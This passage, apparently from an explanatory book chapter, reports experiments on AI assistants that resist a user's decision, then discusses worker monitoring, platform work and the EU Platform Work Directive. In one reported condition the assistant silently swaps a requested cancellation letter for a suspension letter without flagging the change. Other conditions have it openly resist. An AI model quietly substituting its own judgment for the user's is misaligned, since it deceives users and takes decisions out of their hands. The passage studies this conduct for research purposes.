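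After ten rounds of argument for one course, a thoughtful colleague might also ask why the executive had suddenly chosen the other. The executive gave no reason, and a model might behave differently if given one. But the models could have written the email and added their doubts. When the executive asked for their opinion afterwards, they gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases.

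Yang then examined what such behaviour does to people, using an assistant with scripted replies. In a fictional scenario, 360 participants wrote a letter with the assistant in support of a start-up they had invested in. When another investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's response varied:

| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
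|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asks whether the person wants its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resists, citing the earlier work | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questions the decision in general terms | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Questions it using the person's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Writes a letter that only suspends the investment | 12% | 75% | 13% |

In the last group, the assistant showed participants the full letter without marking the change from cancellation to suspension. Participants could hold the letter back or ask for corrections, and anyone who said it should announce a withdrawal got a cancellation letter. Three-quarters sent the suspension letter. They were no more likely than people with the obedient assistant to say that their assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

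Some of the 45 people who sent the substitute letter may have been content with the result. People's decision to cancel was not firm, since 43 per cent of those with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring a suspension. Of the 45, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, but Yang cannot tell whether they had changed their minds before sending the letter or adopted what it said later. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel. They didn't use the override they had, probably because they didn't notice anything to correct. Yang recommends that an assistant point out any such change outside the document and get explicit approval for it.

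The polite request for permission also stopped many people from acting, about as often as open resistance did. Some may have welcomed the pause, but an assistant that asked before every task would tire its user. Yang would reserve such questions for high-stakes decisions.

### Little sister and big brother

The software was at least meant to serve Joan and the investors. At work, the person being monitored is often not the customer. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) illustrates the difference with two bathroom sinks. One scolds children who leave the water running while they brush their teeth, but doesn't report them to anyone. The other records whether restaurant staff wash their hands, so that the employer can reward or punish them. The paper calls the first a "little sister" technology, because it informs people about themselves, and the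 second a "big brother" technology, because it informs others about them.

A system that coaches workers and one that lets managers check on them may use identical sensors, so a worker cannot tell from the device which kind it is. A system can also change from one kind to the other without new hardware. Timmer and colleagues describe Fleetboard, a Daimler system that tracks trucks by satellite and gives drivers feedback to help them save fuel. Fleet managers can see the same data and could use it to check on drivers' breaks and idle time. A driver who agreed to the fuel coaching might not have agreed to those checks.

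A monitoring system can work better when it shares information about its user with other people. In the Australian trucking fleet, fatigue events fell much further once the employer was also told about them. Because a heavy truck crash can kill other people, there is good reason to accept some monitoring of the driver, but less reason to record the driver's lunch breaks. European law draws a similar line for a different purpose. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the European Commission's guidelines let companies use emotion recognition for personal training as long as they don't share the data with human resources staff.

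Timmer and colleagues judge such arrangements by whether the user agrees with the goal and whether participation is voluntary. Monitoring is hardest to defend when neither is true. Participation can be more or less voluntary. The oil company BP offered its staff Fitbit activity trackers and a "Million Step Challenge", which earned them points towards lower health insurance costs. Nobody had to join, and many employees presumably wanted to be fitter anyway. But Timmer and colleagues cite the writer Evgeny Morozov, who doubts that people on tight budgets can really decline such an offer. Health insurers also offer lower premiums to customers who wear trackers. If the discount is €200 a year, customers who refuse a tracker to protect their privacy pay €200 more, which some households can afford far more easily than others.

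### How platform workers respond

Platform work, such as delivering meals or driving passengers through an app, combines all these pressures. The software assigns jobs, sets pay, records ratings and may close a worker's account. About 43 million people in the European Union work this way, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They draw on research by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection for these workers.

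Many workers comply with automated systems even when they think doing so is dangerous. Drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted rides that felt unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Their fear has some basis. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of all the workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

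People who openly resist an automated system can be penalized for it. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it could penalize strikers without identifying them.

Other workers get around the system. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* found that undocumented migrants in Spain delivered food through rented accounts. Renting gave them work that the app would otherwise have denied them, but left them dependent on the account's owner and with little chance of complaining to anyone. The article also found evidence that the delivery company condoned the practice. Companies can get around rules too, as this one did when it responded to a Spanish law on riders' employment status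 with changes that barely affected how it managed them.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), addresses each part of the feedback loop. Most of its rules on automated management also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

| Part of the loop | Main requirements for platforms |
|---|---|
| Observing | Do not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are not working or offering to work, or predict whether they will organise |
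| Informing | Tell workers by their first day what the systems monitor and which factors matter most in decisions, and tell them again before changes that affect their work |
| Deciding | Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| Applying pressure | Do not use the systems to put undue pressure on employed workers |
| Answering back | Explain decisions, reply to a request for review within two weeks, and correct decisions that infringe workers' rights |

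The duty to inform workers before a change resembles renewing consent when a system changes in kind, except that the platform does not need the workers' agreement. Platforms must also consult employed workers' representatives about substantial changes, which gives those workers some collective influence over terms that no courier could negotiate alone.

A person who has to decide on every suspension could simply approve whatever the software recommends. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to employ enough competent staff to oversee the systems, with the authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often the staff use that authority.

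Under the directive, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law also presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The software a company uses to manage its couriers may therefore be evidence that they are employees, even if the company calls them independent.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Two days later, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including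 Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Unions warn that some other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Workers in the late countries still have some protection. Dutch regulators, for example, fined Uber €825 million in August for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. But a case like that takes years and a determined regulator, whereas the directive would give a suspended driver an answer within two weeks.

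### An exit that people cannot afford

Platforms can say that nobody has to work for them, just as the chatbot company can say that Joan was free to close her account. The argument has some merit, because a person who would lose little by leaving will not put up with much, and a company that loses enough people has to treat the rest better.

But leaving costs some people far more than others. Suppose leaving a delivery app would cost one courier €50, because she has savings and a rival app will take her tomorrow, and another €900, because he would go a month without wages. If the app's demands cost each of them €200 in unpaid waiting and risky trips, she leaves and he stays. Being able to leave limits how much the app can demand, but the limit is eighteen times as high for him as for her.

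Many platform workers are closer to the second courier. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. Respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and over half said that at least once in the previous twelve months they had gone a whole day without eating properly because they lacked money. It would be strange to treat their staying as approval of how the app manages them.

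People who can leave sometimes protect those who can't. If a company has to offer all its couriers the same terms, it must improve those terms for everyone to keep the couriers who could leave. Software that sets pay or assigns shifts individually could remove this protection, because the company could then make better offers only to the people it predicts will leave. The protection weakens as the system gets better at estimating what each worker will tolerate.

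The freedom to stop using a system is not enough if people see no reason to stop. Joan could have closed the chatbot on any evening without penalty, but someone who doesn't know why an assistant is praising her plans has little reason to stop listening. Some systems don't need to offer this freedom. A convicted drunk driver may have to keep a breath-test interlock even if they object, because drunk driving endangers other people.

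People who cannot afford to leave need another way for their reasons to affect decisions. The right to a review gives couriers one, provided that the reviewer can reverse the decision and couriers can ask for a review without fear of retaliation. The directive forbids such retaliation. If a worker shows facts that suggest they lost their account for using their rights, the platform must prove it had another reason.

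The directive also makes leaving easier. Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them, so a driver with five years of good reviews does not have to start on another app with none. This helps only if another app is available and treats its drivers differently, and it does not replace the income a driver loses while switching.
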